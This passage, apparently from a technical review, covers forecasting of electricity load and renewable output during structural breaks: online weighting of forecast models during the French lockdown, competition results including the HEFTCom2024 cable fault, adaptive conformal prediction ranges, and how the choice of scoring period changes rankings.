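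Judging each model on its own errors undervalues models that help mainly by offsetting the errors of others. Suppose load is 50,000 MW, and the combination forecast 52,000 MW, model A 53,000 MW and model B 46,000 MW. A had the smaller error, but the combination was too high, and more weight on B would have lowered it. The gradient trick corrects for this by giving a model credit when moving the combination towards its forecast would have reduced the loss, so B gains weight and A loses it.

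The gradient trick reduced errors in the weather data, much more for ML-Poly than for BOA. Pfitzner and colleagues combined 11 temperature forecasts at 33 French stations from March 2020 to September 2023. Equal weights gave a root mean squared error of 1.41°C. The best single model for each station and lead time, chosen with hindsight, gave 1.37°C. ML-Poly's error was 1.38°C when it weighted models by their own errors and 1.24°C with the gradient trick. The trick cut BOA's error from 1.26°C to 1.24°C. The best fixed set of weights, also chosen with hindsight, gave 1.23°C.

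### What the guarantees cover

Both algorithms have a mathematical guarantee. Gaillard and colleagues proved that ML-Poly's total loss exceeds that of the best component model by at most an amount that grows roughly with the square root of the number of days, so the average daily shortfall shrinks towards zero. With the gradient trick, the guarantee is relative to the best fixed mix of models, which is harder to match. The proof assumes nothing about how the data arise, so it still holds if a lockdown occurs partway through the period.

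The guarantee limits only the gap between the combination and its members. If every member is 3,000 MW too high, the combination can be 3,000 MW too high and still satisfy the guarantee.

The theorem's guarantee is also weak over short periods. For 12 models whose losses typically differ from the mixture's by a tenth of the largest possible loss, it allows ML-Poly to trail the best model by up to 28% of that largest loss per day over 30 days. That is more than the models differ by, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for the first month after a break, the period forecasters care about most. Over ten years, the allowance falls below 2%.

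The target is also a model, or mix, that stays fixed for the whole period. If there is a break, the forecaster would like to match the best model before it and the best model after it. The algorithms can be slow to switch. Suppose model A has beaten model B by 5 MW a day for 300 days and holds all the weight. B's record under plain ML-Poly is then −1,500. If a break makes B better than A by 50 MW a day, B's record takes 30 days to climb back to zero, and B gets no weight until then.

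Something similar happened at Chamonix in the Alps, where for about ten days one December nearly all the models forecast temperatures that were too warm. The two exceptions were the 10% and 30% quantiles from a set of weather model runs, which are low by design. Both had been poor on average, so their weights were close to zero before the cold spell and stayed there throughout it, even with the gradient trick.

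A sliding window, which discards results older than a set number of days, speeds up the switch. Météo-France has used BOA with a 60-day window in its operational forecasts for several years. In the tests by Pfitzner and colleagues, however, average accuracy improved as the window got longer, with a large gain by about 360 days, when the window began to include the same season of the previous year. A 500-day window let the weights change much more readily but was still too long for them to adapt to the ten days at Chamonix. Even the 60-day window beat the best single model, so a forecaster who expects breaks can shorten the window and still keep some of the benefit of combining.

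### The Saturday model

Obst and colleagues started with 11 models to combine, including the fixed additive model and its adaptive versions. Nearly all of them overestimated load when the lockdown began. French weekday load had come to resemble a normal Saturday's, so the researchers added a twelfth model, the ordinary additive model with every day labelled as a Saturday.

On its own the forecast was bad, with an average percentage error of 6.09% in the first month, against 4.83% for the ordinary model with no adaptation. But it was too low where the others were too high. The table gives root mean squared errors in MW.

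| Method | 1 Sep 2019–15 Mar 2020 | 16 Mar–15 Apr 2020 | 16 Apr–7 Jun 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary additive model | 1,085 | 2,961 | 1,753 |
| Saturday model | 6,425 | 3,970 | 4,616 |
| Best single model, chosen with hindsight | 979 | 1,902 | 854 |
| Combination without the Saturday model | 1,005 | 2,014 | 745 |
| Combination with the Saturday model | 1,005 | 1,636 | 766 |

In the first month, the combination without the Saturday model had an error of 2,014 MW. This was lower than the average error of its 11 members (2,428 MW), but four of them did better. Adding the Saturday model cut the combination's error by 19%, to 1,636 MW, which was 14% lower than the best single model's error.

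Such a poor model can help by offsetting the errors of the others. Suppose the other models are 2,000 MW too high on average and the Saturday model is 4,000 MW too low. Giving the Saturday model a twelfth of the weight reduces the combined error to 1,500 MW, and giving it a third removes the error entirely. In the French data, ML-Poly gave the Saturday model a large weight almost immediately.

Once the other models have adapted, including the Saturday model makes the combination worse. If the others are right on average, giving a twelfth of the weight to a model that is 4,000 MW too low pulls the combination 333 MW below the actual load. In the later period, the combination's error was 766 MW with the Saturday model and 745 MW without it. The difference was probably small because ML-Poly reduced that model's weight as the others improved. Both errors were at least 10% below that of the best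 single model. By then the adaptive models had lost most of their shared bias, so combining them reduced the error as it normally does.

The timing of the Saturday model's arrival mattered because it joined the combination with no record of past errors. It entered on the first day of the lockdown period with a weight of one-twelfth, and the older members shared the rest in proportion to their previous weights. If it had been a member since September 2019, when treating every day as a Saturday produced errors of more than 8%, it might well have had almost no weight in March, like the cold forecasts at Chamonix.

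The French result therefore depends partly on human judgement. People chose the new member and the day it joined, and they wrote the study after seeing what French load did in lockdown. A forecaster working on 16 March would have had only Italy's first week of lockdown as a guide. That week would have indicated the right direction of change, since Italian load curves were also moving towards the Saturday shape.

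### Mixing training windows

To vary the models in his combination, Ziel fitted each type on eight training windows, of 28, 56, 77, 119, 210, 393, 758 and 1,123 days. A short window lets a model adjust quickly to new habits but doesn't cover a full year. A long window covers the seasons and rare events, but it also includes habits that may be gone for good.

For the first competition day, 18 January 2021, the five shortest windows began in late June 2020 or later, so they contained no data from before the lockdown or from its worst months. The 393-day window began in December 2019 and covered the whole upheaval. The longest began in December 2017 and consisted mostly of normal times. Nobody could have known in advance which window would best describe January 2021, so Ziel combined them using weights instead of choosing one.

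He used four types of model: exponential smoothing, an autoregressive model, an additive model, and a linear regression that starts with a very large number of inputs and drops the weak ones. He then chose models one at a time, each time adding the one that most reduced the combination's error over the latest 60 days. He tried combinations of up to 40 models, and the best had five. Three were linear regressions, two using about three years of history and one using about three months. The other two were an additive model using seven months and an exponential smoothing model.

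In his example for 1 February, the additive model's forecasts tended to be too low and the exponential smoothing model's too high, so their errors partly cancelled out. The models with short windows got more weight for the last hour of the target day than for the first.

Ziel also had to decide whether the weights should differ by hour. Separate weights for each of the 24 hours can follow hourly patterns, but they are noisier than a single set for the whole day because each set is based on only one error per day. He smoothed the weights across neighbouring hours, using recent errors to decide how much to smooth.

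The combination was about 10% more accurate than the best single model over the 60 days used to choose its members, but only about 4% more accurate on the 30 competition days. Some shrinkage is normal, because the members were chosen partly for being lucky in the selection period. The 4% figure is therefore the fairer estimate of the gain from combining.

### The winning combination and the daily changes

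De Vilmarest and Goude also chose members one at a time from 72 candidate models, using errors in the last month before the competition. The error fell sharply while the new members were unlike the existing ones, then rose slowly as the set became too large. Each extra member adds another weight to estimate from the same few months of data, and a near-copy of an existing member adds no variety.

They began with 18 models. These included a Saturday model, which they borrowed from the French study, and the 90% and 99% quantiles of a neural network's forecast. A 99% quantile is too high almost every time, so nobody would use it alone to forecast load, but in a combination it can offset forecasts that are too low.

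For their paper, they tested a tidier version with 28 members: four kinds of model, each with seven kinds of adaptation. The table gives the mean absolute errors in MW over the competition month.

| | Autoregressive | Linear | Additive | Neural network | All 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single member | 14.3 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.3 | 11.2 |
| Combination | 14.4 | 11.4 | 11.7 | 11.9 | 10.9 |

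Combining seven versions of the autoregressive model, or of the linear model, gave slightly worse results than using the best version alone. Combining versions of the additive model or the neural network improved results, as did combining all four kinds of model.

The full combination had an error of 10.9 MW, only about 3% lower than the best single model's 11.2 MW. But that comparison favours the single model, since the winners could identify it only after the month was over. Picking one of the 28 models at random would have given an expected error of 16.9 MW. The practical benefit of the combination was that it did slightly better than the best model without anyone having to guess which model that would be.

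The winners kept changing the combination, though. After a week they replaced two members that a software bug had spoiled. For 1 February they began averaging the combination with two other forecasts, one from a random forest that merged all 72 candidates and one that copied the last similar day. They dropped the copy two days later because it had made the results worse. For Monday 8 February they abandoned the combination and submitted the forecast of a single linear model, which had been their best over the previous week and seemed to do especially well on Mondays. The next day they returned to the combination and the random forest. They then removed the random forest, but brought it back for Sunday 14 February because it seemed to do well on Sundays.

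These decisions rested on very little evidence, because the competition period had contained only three Mondays before 8 February and three Sundays before 14 February. De Vilmarest and Goude's first method would have scored 10.51 MW, which is 0.33 MW better than the 10.84 MW they scored after the changes. That first method still contained the two faulty members, which evidently did little harm to the combined forecast.

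The team concluded, "We should have trusted the aggregation's robustness." The figures support this, but they come from one team in one month and show only the total effect of about ten changes, some of which may have helped. One change lowered the forecast for 5 February, by 3.8% at midday, because load had been unusually low on that date in each of the past three years. This correction and the decision to add the Saturday model in France both used information that the weights could not pick up from recent errors. Switching to whichever model did best last week, by contrast, repeats the algorithm's work with less data.

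### Combinations in other competitions

Three of the top four teams in the post-COVID competition combined several models and based the final weights on recent performance. Farrokhabadi and colleagues call it the first forecasting competition in which such methods dominated so clearly, but they also report that the top teams in M5, a 2020 competition on forecasting Walmart's retail sales, had all combined models.

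Winning teams may combine models because they have more time and skill, so we can't tell from the post-COVID ranking whether combining itself improved their forecasts. The forecaster in second place, who was not among the combiners, finished 0.04 MW ahead of Ziel. Comparisons within a single team are better evidence, because the same people built both the individual models and the combination.

In the load track of GEFCom2014, Haben and Giasemidis took a weighted average of two methods, one that drew on past days at a similar time of year and one that used quantile regression, and varied the weights by week of the month being forecast. Over the whole competition, this combination would have improved on the benchmark by 51.4%, against 48.7% for each of their two best single methods. They warn that they had tuned the weights on some of the same tasks, so the true gain was smaller. In the last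 task, two of their simpler methods beat the combination. In the price track, a team from the French supplier EDF entered a combination of 13 models, which its slides, *probabilistic load forecasts*, list alongside two single-model methods.

Browell and his team, who came second in a 2020 contest on Swedish wind power, combined two models. One, made of many small decision trees, was better in the middle of the distribution, while the other, an additive model, was better at the extremes. They weighted the models separately at each quantile, and the combination beat both in all four regions.

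They also blended their forecasts with those of the winning team. The blend would have won the contest, with a pinball loss of 44.4 against 44.9 for the winner and 47.9 for their own entry. But its whole advantage came from one of the five tasks that counted, and over the other four it was slightly worse than the winner alone. Combining a strong forecast with a weaker one gives a modest and unreliable gain, at least in a contest with no structural break.

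### Cost and resilience

Farrokhabadi and colleagues doubt that grid operators could justify a large combination, because staff have to maintain every member, each one takes computing time, and the improvement may be marginal. The French results from normal times support this doubt. Between September 2019 and mid-March 2020, the combination's error was 1,005 MW, while one adaptive model had an error of 979 MW.

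The weighting takes little computing time. Ziel's took less than a second, and Météo-France needs about a minute on its supercomputer for roughly 2,500 stations and 32 lead times. Most of the work is in producing the member forecasts, and the competition results suggest that a handful of different ones is enough. Ziel kept five, and the 28 members in the winners' paper were variations on four models. Combining can also save some work when a weather model changes. The statistical corrections trained on its old version get worse, and the weights shift away from them until someone retrains them.

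Farrokhabadi and colleagues also answer their own objection by noting that combinations can adapt to sudden changes, so an operator might accept the cost as protection against the next disruption. In the month when French load was hardest to forecast, the combination beat the best single model by 14%, and a forecaster at the time would not have known which single model to pick. But without the Saturday model, the combination did worse than the best single model that month.

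Giving such a model a permanent minimum weight in the combination would avoid the need to detect the break, but it would increase the error in normal months. In the French data, the Saturday model's error in normal months was 6,425 MW, so a fixed weight of one-twelfth would contribute an error of about 535 MW. If that is unrelated to the other members' errors, the combination's total error rises from 1,005 MW to about 1,065 MW, or 6%. An operator who expects a lockdown-sized break once in ten years would probably find that increase too large. To avoid it, the operator could run the unusual model separately and add it to the combination when conditions change, as the French team did, and let the algorithm set the weights.

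## Uncertainty ranges after a break: the 2024 wind and solar competition

HEFTCom, the live competition of 2024, scored forecast ranges, whereas the lockdown studies scored single-number forecasts. A month before the scoring began, a cable fault cut the output of the wind farm that the teams were forecasting. The competition is therefore a good case for studying how a break affects forecasters' stated uncertainty.

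### Ninety days of live forecasts

The teams forecast the combined output of Hornsea 1, a 1.2 GW offshore wind farm, and about 2.4 GW of solar panels in the east of England. By 09:20 each morning they submitted nine quantiles for every half-hour of the next day, 432 numbers in all. Browell and colleagues averaged the pinball loss over all quantiles and half-hours from 20 February to 19 May 2024. The score is in megawatt-hours (MWh) per half-hour. The 3.6 GW portfolio could produce at most about 1,800 MWh in a half-hour.

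In a parallel contest, each team decided how much of the energy to sell a day ahead, and the organisers calculated its revenue from real market prices. Teams could use any data, since the outcomes had not happened yet. The table gives the pinball loss of the leading entries by time of day, with their trading revenue.

| Entry | All hours | 8:00–20:00 | 20:00–8:00 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
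| SVK | 22.18 | 30.88 | 13.48 | £88.88m |
| UI BUD | 23.18 | 30.60 | 15.74 | £88.07m |
| Rnt | 24.64 | 31.93 | 17.35 | £88.29m |
| GEB | 25.16 | 33.32 | 16.99 | £88.18m |
| BridgeForCast | 25.34 | 33.30 | 17.38 | £87.67m |
| quantopia (organisers' reference) | 25.38 | 35.88 | 14.86 | £87.96m |
| Benchmark | 53.58 | – | – | £82.23m |

SVK, a team from the Swedish grid operator, won both contests. It used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It fitted separate models to three sources of weather forecasts and combined them with quantile regression. Most teams used similar methods, and Browell and colleagues attributed the differences in results to how well teams applied them. For example, the best teams chose their inputs by testing them on held-out data, while lower-ranked teams chose theirs by exploring the data beforehand.

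### Who was left at the end

The final ranking lists only 24 of the 66 teams, since many left after a poor start. The organisers filled missed days with the benchmark forecast, so a team that left early has a score close to the benchmark's 53.58 MWh, however good or bad its own forecasts were. One team submitted on a single day and scored 53.56. The lower half of the full results is therefore a poor guide to how well those teams could forecast.

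The upper half is a selected group. The median loss among the 24 finishers was 29.6 MWh, and 22 of them beat the benchmark. A company that copied a typical finisher's method should expect to do worse, because most teams that failed with similar methods are missing from these figures. The finishers' record also makes adapting to the cable fault look easier than it was, because many teams struggled with it in the first weeks, when teams were leaving.

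Early results were also an imperfect guide to skill. BridgeForCast was 13th after a month but finished fifth, with the best results of any team over the last two months. If it had left when similarly ranked teams did, nobody would have seen how well it could forecast. KIT-IAI, the name under which Heidrich and colleagues won two tracks of the BigDEAL Challenge, submitted on only six days. Some teams probably left because 90 consecutive daily submissions were too much work.

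The ranking also leaves out six teams that submitted on nearly every day but never sent the required report on their method. One of them, ProbProfit, submitted nearly 39,000 numbers, and a wildly wrong value for one quantile in one half-hour raised its average loss for the whole competition to 2.6 billion MWh. Without that value, the average would have been 29.47 MWh, about the middle of the finishers.

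None of this affects a comparison between two teams that both submitted every day, since they faced the same conditions.

### The cable fault

On 19 January 2024, a fault in the export cable limited how much power Hornsea 1 could deliver. A public notice appeared under REMIT, a European regulation that requires companies in the energy market to publish the availability of their plants. Neither the organisers nor the teams were watching these notices, and no one identified the problem until after the competition began on 1 February. The organisers then restarted the competition to give teams time to adapt, with 20 February as the first scored day. Browell and colleagues describe missing the notice as their own oversight, because a working forecaster would have known about it.

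The restriction's end date was less certain than its start date. *Hybrid Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition* (Browell), the official web page, gave 17 February as the expected end. The restriction lasted longer, and 64 notices about the export limit had appeared by the end of the competition. The historical data the organisers supplied started in September 2020 and contained no similar period, so no model could have learned the effect from them.

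Teams that forecast wind and solar separately could simply cap the wind forecast at the announced limit. Suppose the cable can carry 400 MWh per half-hour and a team's 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles for the wind farm are 300, 450 and 550 MWh. Capping changes them to 300, 400 and 400 MWh. If the farm delivers whatever the wind allows up to the limit, capping the quantiles of potential output gives exactly the quantiles of delivered output, because a cap never reverses the order of two outcomes.

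A team that forecast only the total could not do this, because the cap's effect depends on how much of the total is wind. If a total of 700 MWh consisted of 600 MWh of wind and 100 MWh of solar, the cap would reduce it to 500 MWh, but if it consisted of 300 MWh of wind and 400 MWh of solar, the cap would change nothing. Browell and colleagues report that teams forecasting the total directly found it harder to adapt. Three-quarters of the teams, including nine of the top ten, had forecast wind and solar separately.

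GEB, a student team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, noticed that the farm's highest output was usually a little below the announced limit (Pu, Fan and colleagues, 2025, *A Hybrid Strategy for Aggregated Probabilistic Forecasting and Energy Trading in HEFTCom2024*). The team therefore multiplied the limit by a factor between 0.9 and 1.0, which it tuned on the latest data using the pinball loss. Other teams rescaled their forecasts or retrained their models on a version of the history with the cap applied.

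The benchmark did not account for the fault, and Browell and colleagues attribute its extremely poor result to this. Its loss was 2.4 times the winner's. SVK's skill score is 59% against the benchmark but only 13% against quantopia, the organisers' more sophisticated entry. In the post-COVID competition, the persistence benchmark already reflected the break and was hard to beat. In HEFTCom, the benchmark still reflected conditions before the break, which made every team look more skilful and led to a larger penalty for missing a day.

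Solar capacity in the region also grew, from 2,609 to 2,741 MW by 19 February, and GEB's model, trained on the smaller figure, forecast too little on sunny days. Pu and colleagues judged that multiplying its forecasts by the growth in capacity would be unreliable, because the new panels were unevenly spread and the capacity data were imperfect. They fitted a correction curve to each quantile and refitted it every day. In a later test on the competition period, daily refitting reduced the solar model's pinball loss from 15.25 to 13.71 MWh. A correction fitted once, on the first ten days, reduced it to 14.06, about three-quarters of the improvement from daily refitting.

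They did not learn a similar correction for wind because they feared overfitting to a few weeks of data. The announced limit was also better information than recent errors. Wind data reached the teams about a week late, compared with a day for solar, so any method that learned from wind errors would have lagged by as much.

### Thirty-seven hours at negative prices

When the wholesale price of electricity falls below zero, generators pay to deliver power. Hornsea 1 was exposed to those prices and stopped generating for seven hours on 23 March, which no team predicted. Similar events followed on 6, 7 and 13 April. Negative prices affected 37 hours of the competition in total, and no team reported a way of handling them.

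A shutdown causes a very large pinball loss. If all nine of a team's quantiles for a half-hour are around 300 MWh and output is zero, the average loss is about 150 MWh, nearly seven times the winner's usual loss. Thirty-seven hours of such losses would add about 2.6 MWh to a team's average over the whole competition, more than twice the gap between first and second place. The ranking probably changed little only because every team made the same mistake.

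The risky hours were at least partly predictable. In *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026) plotted British day-ahead prices for 2023 and 2024 against forecast demand minus forecast wind and solar power. Prices were negative only when that difference was below 5 GW, and then in 10.1% of hours. A forecaster who knew this in 2024 could have given the farm roughly a one-in-ten chance of stopping in such an hour. That risk can barely be expressed with nine quantiles. At night, when there is no solar power, a shutdown probability above 10% puts the 10% quantile at zero, while a probability of 5% only lowers it somewhat.

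### Biased forecasts with good scores

Browell and colleagues checked calibration with reliability diagrams, which plot each quantile's stated probability against the share of outcomes that fell below it. A calibrated team's points lie on the diagonal. If output falls below a team's 50% quantile 60% of the time, the team's forecasts are too high.

Most of the top five teams were calibrated. The runner-up, UI BUD, had a substantial bias, as did a group of other teams that consistently forecast too much power, especially at night. Output at night is almost entirely wind, so these teams probably overestimated the wind farm's output. Browell and colleagues suggest the reduced export capacity as a possible cause. A model trained on the years before the fault would give too much probability to outputs that the cable could no longer carry.

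UI BUD could still come second because a small bias raises the pinball loss only slightly. Suppose the true uncertainty about output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 MWh, and a team has the right spread but sets every quantile 30 MWh too high. Output then falls below its median forecast 62% of the time, which is easy to see in a reliability diagram, but its average loss over the nine quantiles is only about 4.5% higher than it would be without the bias. A rival with no bias but a 5% wider spread, because its information about the weather is slightly worse, would score about the same. With a bias of 60 MWh, the team's loss would be about 18% higher.

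The bias may still have kept UI BUD out of first place. During the day it had the lowest loss of any team, slightly below SVK's. At night its loss was 2.26 MWh higher than SVK's, which accounts for its entire deficit.

The bias would affect users who rely on a single quantile more than the ranking suggests. In the example with the 30 MWh bias, output falls below the 10% quantile 16% of the time. An operator who set reserves expecting this to happen 10% of the time would run short more often than planned.

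### How adaptive conformal prediction works

Capping worked because the teams knew what had changed. Conformal prediction is a way of correcting ranges without knowing why they are wrong. It can be added to any forecasting model, and in its basic form it has four steps:

1. Fit the model on one part of the history and use it to forecast another part.
2. Record the size of each error in that second part.
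3. For a 90% range, find the value that 90% of those errors stay below (slightly more than 90% in small samples).
4. Add that value to the next forecast for the top of the range, and subtract it for the bottom.

If the model already produces quantiles, the forecaster records how far each outcome fell outside the range, using negative distances for outcomes inside it. The correction can then narrow a range as well as widen it.

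The method guarantees 90% coverage if the past errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning any order of them was equally likely. A structural break violates this condition. *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration* (Li, 2026) gives an example from Australia, where the electricity market switched to five-minute settlement on 1 October 2021. A 90% range based on errors from before the switch contained only 51.5% of outcomes over the next 400 days.

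Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a version for changing conditions, which forecasters usually call ACI. It replaces the fixed target miss rate with a working miss rate that moves after every outcome:

*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ* × (*α* − missₜ)

Here *α* is the target miss rate, such as 10%, and *α*ₜ is the working rate for forecast *t*. The term missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if inside, and *γ* is the step size. Each range uses the value below which a share 1 − *α*ₜ of past errors fall.

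Suppose the step size is 0.02. The working rate starts at 10%, so the first range uses the 90th percentile of past errors. If the outcome misses, the rate falls by 0.02 × 0.9, or 1.8 percentage points, to 8.2%, and the next range uses the 91.8th percentile. If the next outcome also misses, the rate falls to 6.4% and the range widens again. Each hit raises the rate by 0.2 points and narrows the range slightly. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the width is stable only when one outcome in ten misses.

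Gibbs and Candès proved that the long-run miss rate approaches the target for any data, even if a break occurs partway through. After *T* forecasts, the working rate equals its starting value plus *γ* times the sum of the differences (*α* − missₜ). The working rate can't drift far below 0 or above 1, because below 0 the uncertainty range is infinitely wide and the next outcome can't miss, while above 1 the range is empty and the next outcome must miss. This limits the sum, so for a 10% target, the average miss rate differs from 10% by at most (0.9 + *γ*) / (*γ* × *T*).

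That limit is loose for small steps. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 in their experiments. With one forecast a day, that step gives a limit of 50 percentage points after a year, which guarantees almost nothing, and 5 points after ten years. A step of 0.05 lowers the limit to about 5 points after one year, but the width then changes sharply from day to day and may often become infinite.

### Tests on prices and load

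In simulations, adaptive conformal inference (ACI) handles a single shift well on average. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes one simulation with a sudden change of level. Ranges based only on errors from before the change covered 81–84% of outcomes, while ACI's ranges covered about 90% at every step size tested.

Target coverage has been harder to reach on real electricity prices. *Adaptive probabilistic forecasting of French electricity spot prices* (Dutot, Zaffran and colleagues, 2024) tested five kinds of quantile model on 2020 and 2021, which included the lockdowns and the price surge that began in September 2021. Only two of the five models reached their target coverage before September 2021, and none did from then on, even though the researchers kept retraining them and their ranges had widened.

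An ordinary conformal correction did not bring coverage up to the target in either period. One problem was that the errors came from a model trained on much older data, so Dutot and colleagues refitted the model just before each day whose error they recorded. Each past error then came from a model as up to date as the one making the next forecast. With this change, coverage reached the target before September 2021 and came much closer to it afterwards. They then used a version of ACI that runs several step sizes at once and combines them with Bernstein Online Aggregation, the method Ziel used for load. Coverage improved again but remained below the target. The best results came from correcting every model in this way and then combining the corrected models.

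At high coverage levels, the combination also gave most weight to random forests for the lower end of the range and to additive models for the upper end. A random forest builds its quantiles from prices it has already seen, so it can't forecast a record price, while an additive model can extend a trend beyond past prices.

Agrawal and O'Sullivan found the opposite at the upper end in Great Britain, where the spikes of 2025 were similar to earlier ones. They forecast every hour of 2025 with several models and applied a conformal correction to one of them, a neural network. They recalculated the correction daily from the latest 60 days of errors. This method is similar to ACI but simpler, with no step size. The table shows the results for 90% ranges. Prices exceeded £200 per MWh in only 52 hours of the year.

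| Method | Coverage, all hours | Coverage above £200 | Average width (£/MWh) | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.5% | 12% | 32.5 | 51.2 |
| Neural network, corrected | 90.0% | 19% | 34.1 | 51.7 |
| Random forest | 91.7% | 71% | 36.6 | 47.8 |
| Combination of three models | 90.0% | 65% | 32.8 | 44.1 |

The correction brought overall coverage to exactly 90%, but it raised the number of covered spike hours only from 6 to 10 and slightly worsened the interval score. It added the same amount to every hour's range, so it could not widen the range only when a spike was likely. The random forest could, because it detected conditions like those of earlier spikes. Even a perfect forecaster would cover fewer than 90% of hours selected afterwards for their high prices, but this selection can't explain a gap between 19% and 65% at nearly the same average width.

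The quality of a conformal range also depends on the forecast at its centre. Chęć and colleagues put conformal ranges around the grid operators' biased load forecasts, both before and after correcting them. In New England, the average pinball loss with the uncorrected forecasts was 162.5 MW, against 74.1 MW for a quantile regression that could correct the bias using recent load and temperature. After they corrected the central forecast, the two methods scored 55.7 and 54.3 MW. The conformal method they used makes the range equally wide on both sides of the forecast. When the forecast is usually too high, the range has to be very wide to reach the outcomes below it, and most of its upper half is unnecessary.

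HEFTCom's cable fault would have caused the same difficulty. The wind forecasts were too high, so the right correction was to lower the upper quantiles to the limit, which narrows the range. A symmetric conformal correction would have widened the range in response to the misses.

### Late widening and average coverage

ACI can react to a break only after an outcome has fallen outside its range. Suppose that half the outcomes fall outside the range after a break, as they did in Australia, and that the forecaster needs to move from the 90th to the 99th percentile of old errors. With a step of 0.005 and one forecast a day, the working rate falls by an average of 0.2 points a day at first, so the change takes more than 45 days. If the new errors are larger than any in the record, no percentile is high enough until the record includes some of them.

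When the date of a break is public, as it was for the cable fault, a forecaster can discard the old errors on that date and start again. Li tested this in a simulation with a large shift. By the 50th forecast after the break, the restarted range's coverage differed from 90% by 3.5 percentage points on average, against 5.2 points for the best of five methods, including ACI, that adjusted to the break using only their own errors. The restarted range's distance from 90% should halve each time the number of new errors quadruples. When little has changed, restarting throws away useful data. Across nine announced breaks in power markets and at a central bank, Li found that restarting ACI on the announced date made a detectable difference only at the one large break.

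ACI's long-run guarantee also doesn't ensure that its ranges are useful. As Dutot and colleagues note, a forecaster could achieve exactly 90% coverage by giving an infinite range nine times out of ten and an empty one once. Less extreme versions occur in practice. In simulations in *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025), ACI built on four standard models covered 91–96% of outcomes overall. But coverage was slow to recover after the shift, and the ranges were on average 1.3 to 2.2 times as wide as those of the paper's own method, which covered 90.5%.

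Load forecasts can have a similar problem. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024), which tested several methods on daily demand in Victoria, Australia, notes that good average coverage does not imply good coverage in extreme heat or at very high demand. Network operators need the range most on those days. *On-line conformalized neural networks ensembles for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices* (2024) used a related feedback rule on European markets and found that the rule's performance varied between markets and coverage levels.

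According to Li, ACI suits an auditor who checks whether a finished quarter had 10% misses, but recent errors from after the break, or knowledge of what changed, are more useful to a trader who needs the next range to be right.

### What a better forecast was worth

HEFTCom's trading contest shows how far a good score translates into money. For each half-hour a team chose an amount *x* to sell at the day-ahead price, and the farms then produced *y*. The organisers settled the difference at the imbalance price, which the market charges or pays for deviations from what a company has sold:

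revenue = *x* × day-ahead price + (*y* − *x*) × (imbalance price − 0.07 × (*y* − *x*)).

The last term represents the effect of the team's own deviation on the price, so large deviations are expensive in either direction. The best amount to sell is

*x* = *y* − (imbalance price − day-ahead price) / 0.14.

If the imbalance price will be £14 higher than the day-ahead price, for example, a team should hold back 100 MWh, so it needs to forecast the gap between the two prices as well as its own output.

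SVK earned £88.88 million over the three months. A team that knew its output perfectly and sold exactly that amount would have earned £92.0 million, only about £3 million more. A team that also knew both prices and always sold the most profitable amount would have earned £105.2 million. No team could have come close to that, because the imbalance price depends on surprises across the whole market. But the figures suggest that once a team has a good output forecast, most of the remaining money is in deciding how much to sell.

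Teams with better output forecasts generally earned more. Among teams with a pinball loss below 31 MWh, excluding one outlier, each 1 MWh reduction in the loss was associated with about £180,000 more revenue (95% confidence interval £110,000 to £250,000). The outlier, LSEG Power Team, ranked sixth in forecasting but 13th in trading, with revenue of £85.71 million. Only SVK, GEB and a student team called Ihubex earned over £500,000 more than they would have by selling their median forecast. By the same regression, a £500,000 gain was equivalent to cutting the pinball loss by 2.8 MWh, or more than 10%. The next best team gained at most £150,000 from its strategy.

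For each half-hour of the day, GEB took the average gap between the two prices over the previous two months and adjusted its sales accordingly. When Pu and colleagues reran the competition period, this strategy earned £88.00 million, compared with £87.62 million from selling the median forecast. Standard time-series models of the price gap earned only £87.62 million to £87.76 million because they reacted too much to noise.

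Rnt instead mostly sold its median forecast, and came second in trading with the third-best forecasts. It used an in-house AI weather model, so its errors probably differed from those of most British wind forecasters. When most of the market expects too much wind, the country runs short of power and the imbalance price rises. Companies that overestimated their output then have to buy the shortfall at the high price, while one that underestimated has extra power to sell. Pinball loss doesn't measure this advantage because it compares each forecast only with the outcome.

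## Which period to score

HEFTCom's restart after the cable fault removed 19 days from the scoring. If the organisers had kept those days, the averages would have included forecasts of power that the cable couldn't carry, and some teams might have ranked differently. Every ranking depends on the period it covers, and a structural break makes that dependence much stronger.

### How one average hides a break

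In an invented example, two models forecast a city's load for a year that includes a 30-day shock. The steady model has an MAE of 10 MW on calm days and 60 MW during the shock. The fast model, which adapts quickly, has MAEs of 13 MW and 25 MW, respectively. The table gives each model's MAE in MW over different evaluation windows.

| Window | Steady model | Fast model |
|---|---|---|
| The 335 calm days | 10.0 | 13.0 |
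| The 30 shock days | 60.0 | 25.0 |
| 90 days including the shock | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| The whole year | 14.1 | 14.0 |
| Two years with one shock | 12.1 | 13.5 |

The two models look equally good over the whole year, but the fast model does better during the shock and the steady model does better in the calm months. The fast model gains 35 MW on each shock day, or 1,050 MW over the 30 days. The steady model gains 3 MW on each calm day, so it needs 350 calm days to catch up. If the scoring window contains the whole shock, the steady model loses when the window is shorter than 380 days and wins when it is longer. The organiser's choice between a one-year and a two-year window therefore determines which model wins.

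Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, looked at forecasts of US inflation by the Federal Reserve and by a panel of professional forecasters. Both were too low in the 1970s and too high for two decades after 1980. A standard test over the whole period found no sign of bias in either (p-values of 0.81 and 0.80). When Rossi repeated the test in a window that moved through the data, it found evidence of bias in both.

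### The forecaster's dilemma

People who care about crises are tempted to score only the crisis days. Suppose load exceeds 1,000 MW on ten days of a 100-day summer. On 20 hot days the true chance of this is 40%, and on the other 80 days it is 2.5%. A skilled forecaster states exactly those probabilities, while an alarmist says 90% every day. Their average Brier scores, where lower is better, are:

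| Forecaster | All 100 days | The ten days above 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Alarmist | 0.73 | 0.01 |

The Brier score is proper, but discarding the other 90 days destroys that property. Someone who sees a 10% chance of a high load, and knows that only high days count, expects a penalty of

0.1 × (1 − *p*)²

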